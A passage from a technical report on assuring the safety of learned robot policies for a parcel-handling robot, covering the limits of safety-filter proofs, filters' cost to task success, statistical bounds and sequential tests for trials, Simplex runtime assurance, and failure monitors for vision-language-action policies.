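A proof may not hold if the robot's dynamics differ from those it assumes. A heavy parcel can reduce braking by more than the table allows, and the radio link alone in the Siemens humanoid cell added a delay of 0.03 seconds. Many proofs also assume that the controller adjusts its commands continuously, whereas real controllers hold each command until the next one. Michaux and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover this, but the effect is probably small because their arm receives 1,000 commands a second. Uncertainty in mass is a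 more serious problem for the parcel robot. Its arm may be holding anything from an empty box to 20 kg, so the proof must allow for a much wider range than the 3% in ARMOUR's tests, which makes the robot move more cautiously.

Agarwal measured the effect of perception errors in simulation by replacing the estimated position of a moving hazard with the true one. A run counted as a collision if the hazard was more than 1 mm out of place. Collisions occurred in 46% of runs without a filter, 22% with the filter using camera-based estimates, and 18% with the filter using the true position. Most of the remaining collisions therefore had causes other than perception errors, such as parts of the arm that the filter didn't guard. But in 6 of 624 runs, the software that identifies the hazard chose the wrong object, so the filter guarded that object instead, and no allowance for measurement error can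 correct this.

Wilkinson and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the sensors never underestimate an obstacle. Even with noiseless simulated sensors, their filter avoided collisions in only 91% of runs. They attribute the collisions to obstacles the cameras never saw, objects that slipped in the gripper, and contacts in the simulator that disturbed the arm's movement.

A person who runs or stumbles can exceed 2 m/s. It is practical to assume a higher speed if the arm stops quickly. For a person running at 3 m/s, the arm in the example needs 0.70 m instead of 0.42 m. The larger distance helps only if the sensors detect the person in time, and a worker who steps out from behind a stack of parcels may already be closer than 0.70 m.

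A quadratic program may have no solution, for instance if avoiding one obstacle requires the arm to move left and avoiding another requires it to move right. Agarwal's filter then passes on the policy's original command, so the robot is unprotected when it most needs protection. RTD and ARMOUR handle this better because every plan includes a stop that the software has already checked. Both still depend on a stopped robot being safe, but a humanoid that stops mid-step can fall.

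Designers can respond to these objections by adding margins. If the measured distance may be wrong by up to 0.15 m, the filter subtracts 0.15 m from every reading. This restores the guarantee as long as the error never exceeds 0.15 m, but margins add up. The required distance increases from 0.42 m to 1.43 m when the filter allows for that error, a delay of 0.1 seconds, a person running at 3 m/s and braking of only 4 m/s². A robot that needs this much room will often stand still in a busy aisle.

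Another response is to accept a probabilistic guarantee. Wan and colleagues describe a method that bounds the error of a learned perception system with high probability, provided the robot stays near the conditions in its training data. This is more realistic than an absolute guarantee, but the probability has to be very high. If the bound holds in 99.9% of approaches and people approach the robot ten times an hour, it fails about once every 100 hours. That is 10,000 times the rate of equipment failures that Performance Level d allows.

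A proof's premises about the robot are fairly well supported, because engineers can measure braking and delay and add a margin. The premise about perception is weaker. A rated scanner with a known detection limit supports it much better than a camera and a neural network do.

### What filtering costs in task success

A safety filter changes the policy's movements, which may take the robot into situations that its training data didn't include. The robot may then be safe but unable to finish the job. In tests on real robots in 2025 and 2026, the loss in task success ranged from none to almost total.

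Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, put a barrier-function filter around two VLAs, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5. A Franka arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle always blocked the direct path. Each policy had learned the task from 200 demonstrations. In the ordinary training set, the demonstrator always took the direct path. In two other sets, 150 of the demonstrations showed varied paths without an obstacle in the way, or different ways around one. The table gives success rates over 20 runs, whether or not the arm hit the obstacle:

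| Task and VLA | No filter | Filter | Filter, varied paths | Filter, ways around obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The filter prevented every collision, whereas without it the arm hit the obstacle in every run and so had a safe success rate of zero. The filter cut π0.5's success rate to nearly zero, but training on more varied demonstrations raised it above its original level. The filter was still needed to prevent collisions. When Huang and colleagues switched it off for the sponge task, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of runs after training on varied paths, and in only 50% when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

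A filter can also keep the robot on the policy's path and change only its speed. The filter in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) turns each short sequence of commands from the policy into a trajectory and adds a braking manoeuvre along the same path. Before each small step, it calculates where the person could be by the time the robot has stopped. If the robot and the person could come into contact, the robot carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check. The policy's inputs are camera images and joint angles, not speeds, so slowing the robot does not produce unfamiliar inputs.

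The filter was tested on a Franka arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a person's hand, and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. In the sorting task, the robot wasn't allowed to touch the person. In the other two, it could make contact below an energy limit, such as 0.265 joules for a free hand and 0.014 joules for a trapped one. Over 30 runs for each of four combinations of task and policy, the average success rate was 79% without the filter and 80% with it. The unfiltered robot violated its safety limits 56% of the time, and the filtered robot never did. In the sorting task, the success rate was 43% with a barrier-function filter and 80% with braking along the path.

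The comparison somewhat favors braking, because the person eventually moved out of the way. If a fallen box blocks the path, a robot that can only slow down will wait forever. The tests by Huang and colleagues favor steering instead, since their robot could succeed only by going around. The parcel robot encounters both people and fallen boxes, so it probably needs to brake for people and steer around boxes.

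Adapting a policy to work with a filter can itself reduce performance. Römer and colleagues first had to translate their policy's commands into joint movements. In simulation, this translation alone reduced the success rate from 91% to 70%, and switching on the filter reduced it to 69%. A buyer should therefore compare the complete filtered system with the original policy.

Agarwal's hardware test used a small SO-101 arm, which placed objects while somebody carried a bottle or box across its path. The arm touched the hazard in 11 of 16 runs without the filter and in 3 of 16 with it. It completed the task 13 times without the filter and 11 times with it, a difference too small to mean much after so few runs. Agarwal treats the drop in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee, because the real system relaxes several of the proof's assumptions.

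Wilkinson and colleagues ran π0.5 with a safety filter on a Franka arm that moved a banana into a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way. The arm completed the task twice in one continuous trial, and the barrier function stayed positive throughout. This shows that the filter can run fast enough on real sensors, but one trial is too few to estimate a failure rate. Over 1,600 simulated runs, the filter increased overall success from 49% to 56%, because collisions had spoiled many of the unfiltered runs. But in tasks that varied the object to pick up, success fell from 50% to 39%. The VLA sometimes kept reaching for an object that the filter prevented it from touching.

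Filters can also get a robot stuck when no VLA is involved. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes this problem. If an obstacle lies exactly between the gripper and its goal, the safe command closest to moving forward may be to stay still. The safety proof still holds, but the arm stops and a person has to intervene.

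### Harms that a safe distance misses

The filters above mostly protect against collisions by keeping the robot away from things. An arm can keep every required distance and still drop a parcel, crush it or put it on the wrong belt.

Suppose the robot carries a parcel on a flat tray with a friction coefficient of 0.4 (an illustrative value). The parcel starts to slide if the tray brakes harder than 0.4 × 9.8 = 3.9 m/s². Full braking at 5 m/s² would keep the arm away from the person but might throw the parcel at them. If the arm limits its braking to 3.9 m/s², the value of *h* in the worked example falls from 0.08 m to −0.04 m, so the arm has to start braking earlier. Proving that the arm avoids the person and the parcel stays on the tray requires a model of the forces between tray and parcel. *Serving Time* (Brei, Michaux and colleagues, 2023) provides one for unsecured objects. Its method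 calculates the range of contact forces possible when the friction and the object's properties are uncertain, and allows only movements that keep the object in place. A suction gripper would need a different model.

A proof can more easily cover collisions between a held parcel and its surroundings. When Wilkinson and colleagues left the held object out of their filter, the share of simulated runs without a collision fell from 91% to 77%. Their proof assumes that the object stays fixed in the gripper, so it covers a parcel that sticks out but not one that falls.

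The robot has to touch a parcel to pick it up, so a filter that forbids all contact would stop it from working. Wilkinson and colleagues remove the target object from the map of obstacles, so the filter no longer protects it from being crushed. Limiting grip force would help, but the right limit depends on the contents, and a camera can't show whether a box contains books or light bulbs.

A VLA can keep every distance correct and still pick up the wrong object, such as a bottle of acid instead of a bottle of water. To rule this out, the specification would have to define which object the instruction refers to and what the robot may do with it. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites earlier work that adds such semantic constraints to a barrier-function filter. The filter can enforce them rigorously, but only after other software has recognised the object, and there is no proof that the recognition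 is correct.

Some harms are hard to write as a formula. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) deals with a robot that spills the contents of a bag. The method learns a barrier function from the internal representation of a network that predicts what the cameras will see, rather than from a model of the bag. On a real robot, the unfiltered commands always lifted and spilled the bag. A simpler filter, which switches between the original command and a safe one, lifted the bag the least but hardly let the robot move it along the table. A learned barrier offers a smoother compromise, but a network estimates the boundary between safe and unsafe, so the evidence that the boundary is in the right place has to come from trials.

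## What trials can establish

Trials directly measure how often a learned policy succeeds, but chance affects every result. Statistical methods can use the results to calculate a bound on the true success or failure rate. Such bounds are tight enough to check a promise about how reliably a robot unloads parcels, but far too loose to show that a person detector fails less than once in a million hours.

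### From a few runs to a bound

Suppose the parcel robot succeeds with 19 parcels out of 20. Its observed success rate is 95%, but a worse robot could have had a lucky day. The lower bound is the true success rate *p* at which a result this good would happen only 5% of the time. The chance of at least 19 successes in 20 runs is

20*p*¹⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*²⁰

This probability equals 5% when *p* is 0.784, so the 95% lower bound is about 78%. The 95% describes the method, not this particular robot. If many testers calculate bounds this way, at most 5% of them will get a bound above the true rate.

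The calculation is simpler when nothing fails. If the failure rate is *q*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. So if the robot handles 300 parcels without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails on at most about 1% of parcels.

| Result | Observed success rate | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 78.4% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 86.1% |
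| 99 of 100 | 99% | 95.3% |
| 300 of 300 | 100% | 99.0% |
| 9,900 of 10,000 | 99% | 98.8% |

For 20 successes in 20 trials, Gao and colleagues give a lower bound of 83.2% instead of 86.1% because they use a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Both figures are correct, but a buyer comparing two robots should check that their makers used the same convention.

According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), papers on robot hands typically report only 10 to 20 real trials per condition, without confidence intervals. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, puts the uncertainty after 10 trials at about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. Reducing this to 10 points takes about 100 trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) also recommends that many trials for reporting a single rate.

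A tester can bound the whole distribution of a policy's performance as well as its success rate. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this with as few runs as possible. For the parcel robot, such a bound could cover the share of parcels that take longer than 8, 10 or 12 seconds.

To demonstrate a 99% success rate with 95% confidence, a maker must test the robot on at least 299 parcels, and with exactly 299 the robot must not fail once. A robot with a true success rate of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of passing that test. With 5,000 parcels, the robot may fail up to 38 times and still pass, and the same robot passes more than 99% of the time. A robot with a true success rate of exactly 99% passes either test less than 5% of the time, so the larger test mainly protects makers of good robots.

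### Three million hours without a failure

The failure rate of a safety function is measured per hour instead of per parcel. If dangerous failures happen at random at a rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*), which falls to 5% when *λT* is about 3. The Performance Level d limit is one dangerous failure per million hours, so showing by testing alone that a safety function stays below it takes about 3 million hours without a failure, or 342 years for one robot that runs day and night. A single failure extends the test to about 540 years.

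Even then, a robot that only just met the requirement would fail the test 19 times out of 20. To have a 90% chance of passing, its true failure rate would have to be almost 30 times lower than the limit.

Engineers avoid this problem for conventional equipment by testing the parts and calculating the rest. A laboratory can put a contactor through ten years of switching in a few weeks, but it can't speed up the testing of a learned person detector in the same way.

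Staged tests help somewhat. At ten approaches an hour, the limit is one missed approach in ten million, so a test needs 30 million approaches without a miss. A rig that presented a dummy every ten seconds would need nine and a half years. The dummies would also have to vary as much as real workers do in clothing, posture and what they carry.

### Can a fleet supply the hours?

Most fleets are still too small to accumulate 3 million hours, or 342 robot-years of continuous operation, quickly. A thousand robots that each work 4,000 hours a year would take nine months. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots unload 800,000 boxes each week. At the parcel robot's target of 500 an hour, that would amount to 1,600 hours a week, so 3 million hours would take 36 years.

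A bigger problem is that the calculation treats all robots and sites as alike. A thousand sites might each run one robot for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, but at ten of them the parcels come in shiny wrapping that confuses the person detector. Those ten sites contributed only 30,000 hours, so the data are compatible with a failure rate there of one per 10,000 hours. That is a hundred times the limit, and the workers at those sites would be exposed to it even if the fleet's average were within the limit.

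Fleet data also include only the failures that somebody notices. If a detector would have missed a person during an hour when nobody came near the robot, that hour looks the same in the data as a safe one.

The robots would also have to work near people for 3 million hours before anyone knew whether that was safe. A manufacturer can avoid this by keeping the rated scanner in charge of stopping while the learned detector only records what it would have done. Comparing the two logs shows which people the detector missed. This is a good way to find the detector's weaknesses, but it would still take a very long time to establish a rate near one in a million hours.

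### Toyota's blind trials

Many trials compare policies with each other instead of measuring one against a fixed target. The most careful example is *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025), in which a team at the Toyota Research Institute tested whether a robot learns a task better if its policy has already trained on many others. The team trained these multitask policies, which it calls *large behavior models*, on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. It then fine-tuned them on individual tasks and compared them with policies trained from scratch on a single task. The comparison took 1,800 real runs and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

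For the real runs, Barreiros and colleagues arranged the objects on the table and ran every policy once from that arrangement, in random order, before moving to the next. Changes in the light during the day therefore affected all policies about equally. The operator didn't know which policy was in control, and used an image overlaid on the camera view to put the objects back in the same places. Each policy had 50 real runs or about 200 simulated runs per task and condition.

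The operators scored each real run by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other people checked about 27% of the nearly 2,700 runs and found a discrepancy of 2.31% in the success rate and 6.25% across all the questions. Errors of this size hardly matter if one policy succeeds twice as often as another, but they would invalidate a test of the parcel robot's 99% success rate, because they exceed the failure rate the test is meant to measure.

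Comparing several policies at once creates more chances for a false result. Three policies make three pairs, so the team used the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted 5% error rate among the pairs. The team applied it separately to each task. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one false difference across all 16 could be as high as 56%.

Averaged over tasks, the fine-tuned multitask policies did better than the single-task ones, but the results for individual tasks were less clear. On 16 simulated tasks under normal conditions, the fine-tuned policy was significantly better on three and significantly worse on one, turning a cup upside down. Chance doesn't explain that failure, because the robot never left its starting position in 89 of the 200 runs. On five long and difficult real tasks, such as coring and slicing an apple, success rates distinguished the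 policies on only two tasks, while the share of steps completed distinguished them on four.

With 50 runs, the confidence interval for a success rate is generally 20 to 30 percentage points wide, according to the team's project page. The team warns that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise". Anyone can recheck the team's comparisons because it has published the run outcomes in *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models* (2026).

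The trials are better evidence about the tested policies than about how to train them. Training involves chance, so a second network trained on the same data might do better or worse, and the confidence intervals don't account for this variation. After the trials, the team discovered that a coding error had scaled some of the training data wrongly. The measured success rates are still valid for the policies trained on that data.

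### Tests that may stop early

An ordinary statistical test allows only one look at the results, after a number of runs fixed in advance, even if completing all 50 runs seems wasteful when one policy is obviously better after 15. Someone who checks after every few runs and stops at the first significant difference is more likely to get a false result, because each look adds another chance of one. With five evenly spaced looks, that chance rises from 5% to about 14%.

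The same trick can make a bad robot pass an acceptance test. Say the parcel robot succeeds with only 98% of parcels, and its maker restarts the count after each failure until the robot has 299 successes in a row. On average, this takes about 21,000 parcels, or 58 hours at one parcel every ten seconds. The maker can then present the 299 parcels without a failure as proof of a 99% success rate.

*Sequential tests* let testers check results repeatedly because their stopping rules account for the repeated checks. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called STEP. The tester first chooses the maximum number of runs and the permitted error, usually 5%. Before the runs begin, a program calculates whether to stop or continue for each possible pair of success counts after each run, keeping the total error within the limit. STEP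 needed up to 32% fewer runs than earlier sequential tests.

A tester can stop a trial sooner when the success rates being compared are further apart. In one experiment, a robot folded a towel using two versions of a policy, one of which had trained for longer. The versions succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 runs each, and STEP would have detected the difference after 19 to 23 runs per version. In another, a robot put a carrot on a plate with more or fewer distracting objects present, and succeeded in 59% and 68% of 100 runs. No test could establish whether this difference was real. Snyder and colleagues estimate that doing so would take about 500 runs per condition, roughly ten times the usual number in robotics.

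A newer test called N-SCORE, which Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe, also accepts partial credit, such as the share of a task's steps that the robot completed. It works like a bet that the new policy is better than the old one. The bettor starts with a stake of 1 and, after one run of each policy, multiplies it by

1 + *ξ*(new score − old score)

Scores lie between 0 and 1, and *ξ* is a fraction that the bettor chooses before seeing the results. If the new policy isn't better, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can stop as soon as the stake reaches 20 and conclude, with an error rate of at most 5%, that the new policy is better. With *ξ* = 0.5, a win multiplies the stake by 1.5, a loss halves it and a tie leaves it unchanged. Eight wins without a loss are enough, since they bring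 the stake to 25.6. Such a test is *anytime-valid*, meaning that the guarantee holds whenever the tester stops.

The team applied N-SCORE to the Toyota results and found savings of up to 70% compared with completing every planned run, but this figure is for simulated runs scored with partial credit:

| Test | Five simulated tasks | Five real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All planned runs | 2,000 | 500 |
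| STEP, success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, success or failure | 1,488 | 388 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 598 | 286 |

On real robots, N-SCORE with partial credit saved 43%. The savings also depend on how many runs the Toyota team had planned, since a shorter plan would have left fewer runs to save.

Partial credit gives more information per run, but it measures progress through a task rather than how often the robot completes it. In the apple-slicing task, it distinguished the policies after 29 runs each, while no test based on success alone could distinguish them after all 50. One policy got further through the task, but it didn't necessarily finish more often. Such progress matters to a developer deciding which policy to improve, but a warehouse manager needs to know how often parcels reach the belt.

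An error rate of 5% also doesn't mean that 95% of the announced improvements are real, although the theorem in the N-SCORE paper is written as if it did. If only ten of the 100 changes a developer tests help, the test will wrongly approve up to four or five of the other 90. Even if it finds all ten real improvements, almost a third of the approved changes may be useless.

A sequential comparison alone doesn't give the success rate a buyer wants. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends that anyone who stops a test early report a *confidence sequence* instead of an ordinary confidence interval. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that remains valid whenever the test stops.

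### Adding simulated runs

Simulated runs cost much less than real ones, but the simulator may be wrong. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) propose a method called SureSim that uses a few real runs to correct many simulated ones. The tester recreates each real scene in the simulator and compares the two results. In its simplest form, the estimate is

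average of the additional simulated runs + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

Suppose the parcel robot succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated runs. The tester also has 50 pairs of runs, each with one real and one simulated run of the same scene. The robot succeeds in 40 of the real runs (80%) and 44 of the simulated ones (88%). The simulator overstates the success rate by 8 percentage points on these scenes, so the corrected estimate is 90 − 8 = 82%.

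Whether this is better than simply using the 50 real runs depends on which scenes the simulator gets right. Both simulators in the following table predict 44 successes, so the correction is the same:

| | Good simulator | Poor simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 39 | 35 |
| Success only in the simulator | 5 | 9 |
| Success only in reality | 1 | 5 |
| Failure in both | 5 | 1 |
| Variance of the difference | 0.114 | 0.274 |
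| Approximate 95% margin | ±9.5 points | ±14.6 points |

The 50 real runs alone have a variance of 0.16 and a margin of about ±11.1 points. The good simulator reduces the margin as much as 18 extra real runs would. The poor one increases it, because its successes are unrelated to the real ones and subtracting them only adds noise. Even a million simulated runs would leave a margin of ±14.5 points, because the uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs. Simulation helps only if the differences between the paired results vary less than the real results do.

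Badithela and colleagues found the same pattern with a real Franka arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They tested one policy on all of the objects, though it had learned only to put a tomato on a plate. With 60 paired objects and 700 additional simulated ones, SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25% for this policy and by over 20% for a version of the vision-language-action model π0.

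When the team left out the most difficult starting position, π0's average score rose to 98% and simulation no longer saved any real trials, because the differences between real and simulated scores had a higher variance (0.029) than the real scores themselves (0.014). The same problem is likely to arise with industrial robots, which also have to succeed nearly every time. If the parcel robot fails with 1% of parcels, the simulator has to predict the result correctly for more than about 99% of parcels before it saves any real trials.

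The method's proof also assumes that the real and simulated scenes come from the same population. In the π0 experiment, the additional objects came from an online collection, and the policy's average simulated score was 0.77 on them, compared with 0.82 on copies of the real objects. The difference may be due to chance, but if the additional objects were harder, the estimate was almost 0.05 too low for the real objects, and the correction could not reveal this error.

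### What every bound assumes

All these methods assume that the trials are independent and come from the stated operating conditions, that the policy stays the same, and that the scoring is honest. A 95% confidence level doesn't account for the possibility that one of these assumptions is false.

The bound applies only to the conditions the trials were drawn from, which may differ from the operating conditions. Suppose the parcel robot succeeds with 99.5% of parcels in ordinary trailers and 50% in the worst-packed 2% of trailers, which the staff leave out of the test because they would hold up the dock. The robot's true success rate is then 98.5%, below the promised 99%, and more trials in ordinary trailers would not reveal the shortfall. The towel experiment has a similar limit. Its 50 runs per version were ten repetitions from each of five starting positions, so they show which version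 is better from those five positions, but not from other positions on the table.

*Independence* means that one result doesn't make another more or less likely. Parcels from the same trailer break this assumption because they often share packaging, lighting and a careless loader. If *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same trailer, *n* parcels in groups of *m* are worth only about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

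independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, which is an illustrative value, 5,000 parcels from 10 trailers are worth only 193. That is too few to support a claim of 99%, even without a single failure. Taking 25 parcels from each of 200 trailers is worth about 2,270. Gao and colleagues note that trials may also be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated industrial tasks, each job starts from whatever state the previous jobs left behind. Its developers therefore recommend treating a whole run as one observation or correcting for the dependence, and they warn that such corrections can be unreliable when there are few runs.

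If the policy changes during the test, the result is an average over different versions. Suppose one version succeeds with 99.6% of parcels in the first half and its replacement with 98.6% in the second. The combined 99.1% looks like a pass, but the version now working in the warehouse isn't good enough. A policy that learns in use keeps changing, so its past success rate is always an average over earlier versions.

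Scoring can be misleading even when no one lies. If a robot succeeds in 19 of 20 runs and the tester dismisses the one failure as the operator's mistake, the record becomes 19 out of 19, and the lower bound on the success rate rises from 78% to 85%. Testers should therefore decide which runs to exclude before they know the results, or at least without knowing which policy was in control. An automatic judge that misses half of all failures also makes the robot look more reliable than it is. With such a judge, the upper bound on the failure rate after *n* runs without a recorded failure is about 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*.

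Reusing a test after tuning the policy on it can invalidate the guarantee, even if every run is fair. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a policy, each with a true success rate of 90%, tests each one 50 times and keeps the version with the highest score. There is a 50% chance that at least one version will succeed 49 or 50 times. For 49 successes, the usual calculation gives a lower bound of 90.9%, which is above the true rate, so a bound meant to hold with 95% confidence holds only 50% of the time for the chosen version. If the developer also adjusts the policy to the particular scenes in the test, the score may rise further without any improvement in other scenes.

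The developer could apply the Bonferroni correction and divide the permitted error by 20, but even 50 successes in 50 runs would then support a success rate of only 88.7%. It is usually better to choose a version first and then test it on new scenes. The warehouse can enforce this by selecting the trailers for the acceptance test only after the maker delivers the final version.

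## Runtime monitors and what an alarm is worth

Trials measure how often a robot fails on average, but they don't show whether the current cycle is going wrong. A *runtime monitor* tracks the robot as it works and raises an alarm when failure or danger is likely. Whether the alarm helps depends on the response to it.

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a tight turn in an F-16, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice warned of the low altitude and an instructor in another aircraft radioed three times, but the unconscious pilot couldn't respond (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

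### A trusted component in charge of an untrusted one

Engineers call this kind of protection *runtime assurance*. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes its best-known form, the *Simplex architecture*, which was 20 years old by then. An unverified advanced controller normally runs the machine, and a decision module switches to a simple baseline controller when necessary to keep the machine safe. Only the baseline controller and the decision module need certifying in advance. On the parcel robot, the advanced controller would be the learned policy, the baseline controller a braking program, and the decision module a check on distances and speeds.

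ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, applies the same idea to functions too complex to verify by conventional means. It surrounds the function with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. A robot maker can borrow this structure but can't cite an aviation standard as proof that a machine meets robot standards.

The safety filters described earlier change a command as little as possible, whereas Simplex hands control to a fallback program. A *latched* system keeps the fallback running until a release condition is met, such as a worker leaving the trailer and pressing a reset button. An *unlatched* system returns control to the policy as soon as the robot is back in a safe state. This saves time, but if the policy keeps moving the arm toward the same person, the arm may alternate between advancing and braking.

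Like a safety filter, Simplex can treat the policy as a black box. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex because it lets the policy act freely only while the conditions that make its behaviour safe hold. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers can change the advanced controller without repeating the safety verification, but they warn that engineers still need some confidence in that controller before relying on runtime assurance.

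### What must hold for the fallback to help

A monitor can't detect a danger that its sensors can't pick up, such as a worker hidden behind a stack of parcels. Two similar person detectors may share the same blind spots, in which case the second adds little. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore favours combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor.

An alarm must also leave enough time to act. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no braking program can stop it in time. Simplex therefore distinguishes states that are merely allowed from *recoverable* ones, from which the baseline controller can keep the machine safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule, which switches to the baseline controller when the state could leave the recoverable set before the next check.

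In the earlier example of an arm approaching a person, full braking would have left a margin of 0.08 m between them. Suppose the decision module checks 50 times a second and the policy can accelerate the arm at 5 m/s². In the 0.02 seconds between checks, the policy could reduce that margin by about 0.10 m. The module would therefore have to switch before the margin fell to 0.10 m, and at 0.08 m it might be too late.

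Finally, the fallback has to work from the state the robot is in. A humanoid with one foot in the air may not be able to stop safely, so researchers have built monitors that predict whether a stop will succeed. If a 20 kg parcel is already sliding off the parcel robot's gripper, braking won't hold it, but lowering the arm might make the fall harmless.

Software can check this condition by simulating the fallback from the current state and confirming that it ends in a state where the robot can safely remain, such as a standstill. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that such checks can replace advance verification of the baseline controller. In one of its case studies, neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands still prevented collisions in groups of F-16s. But the simulation has to be accurate,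 and Hobbs and colleagues note that prediction errors can grow as the recovery manoeuvre gets longer.

### Monitors for learned policies

Most monitors for learned policies predict whether the robot will fail at its task, not whether it will hurt someone. They repeatedly compute a score during a run and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The *detection rate* is the share of failed runs with an alarm, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of successful runs with one.

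*Disagreement between plans.* Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. If one plan takes the arm to the left of an obstacle and the next takes it to the right, something may be wrong. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel that samples many possible plans at each step, measures how much their distribution has shifted since the last step, and adds up the shifts over the run. It samples many plans because a policy may have two good ways to do a task, so any two plans can differ by chance.

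This method misses failures in which the robot's plans agree with each other but are wrong, for example when it consistently plans to put a parcel in the wrong place. Sentinel therefore also sends video, the task, the elapsed time and the time limit to a vision-language model, which judges whether the robot is making progress. In simulated tests where most failures were of this kind, plan disagreement alone caught 44% of failures, while the two methods together caught 93%. The vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to respond, longer than the parcel robot's entire cycle.

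*Internal activations.* *SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that reads the numbers in the last layer of a VLA before the model turns them into movements. These numbers looked similar across failures at different tasks, so a small network could learn to recognise failure in general. Each run used to train it needs only a label for success or failure. The monitor adds less than a millisecond per decision. In simulation, it gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one 81% of the time on familiar tasks and 78% on unfamiliar ones.

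Labelling a whole run as failed also counts the normal movements before the failure as failing. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor to find the moment in a failed run when the score should rise, without anyone marking it by hand.

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear formula to estimate from the policy's activations how much of the task remains. Training the formula requires only successful runs. If a parcel normally takes 10 seconds, 40% of the task should remain after 6 seconds. If the formula gives 70%, the robot is 30 percentage points behind, and the monitor raises an alarm if that gap exceeds its threshold.

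*Attention to the right objects.* For an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the bowl, the plate, other objects and the gripper influence the policy's next movement. It compares this pattern with that of a successful run, allowing for differences in speed, and stops the robot if the pattern deviates for three seconds. In most of the failures it did not detect, the policy attended to the right object but the robot physically missed it. A parcel robot whose suction cup slips off the correct bag would fail in much the same way.

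The table gives the main results. Its figures for *SAFE* come from Bhardwaj and colleagues, who compared two versions of *SAFE* with their own monitor.

| Monitor | Test | Failures caught | False alarms | Typical time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agia's Sentinel | Real robot pushing a chair, 10 failures and 10 successes | 100% | 10% | 9.6 seconds |
| *SAFE*, without memory | Simulation, 300 failures and 300 successes | 77% | 5% | 75% of the way through |
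| *SAFE*, with memory | Same runs | 72% | 5% | 53% of the way through |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues' progress probe | Same runs | 64% | 5% | 60% of the way through |
| Darwish and colleagues' OGAM | Simulation with four VLAs, 118 failures and 402 successes | 87–100% | 3–5% | 5–12 seconds out of 20 |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the robots, tasks and kinds of failure differ. Sentinel's 100% is based on only ten failures, so its true detection rate could be as low as 74% (at 95% confidence). OGAM ignores the first two seconds of a run and then needs three seconds of deviation, so it can't stop the run before five seconds, which would be halfway through a parcel cycle.

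Results on real robots can be much less stable. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested six tasks on a Franka arm and measured how often their monitor scored a moment after a failure higher than a normal moment. Guessing would give 50%. They report an average of 78%, although their six task results average 72%. The monitor reached 92% for moving an open bag of candy but only 26% for pouring coffee beans. Its result for coffee beans rose to 84% when that task was left out of its training, which suggests that ten failures per task are too few for reliable results.

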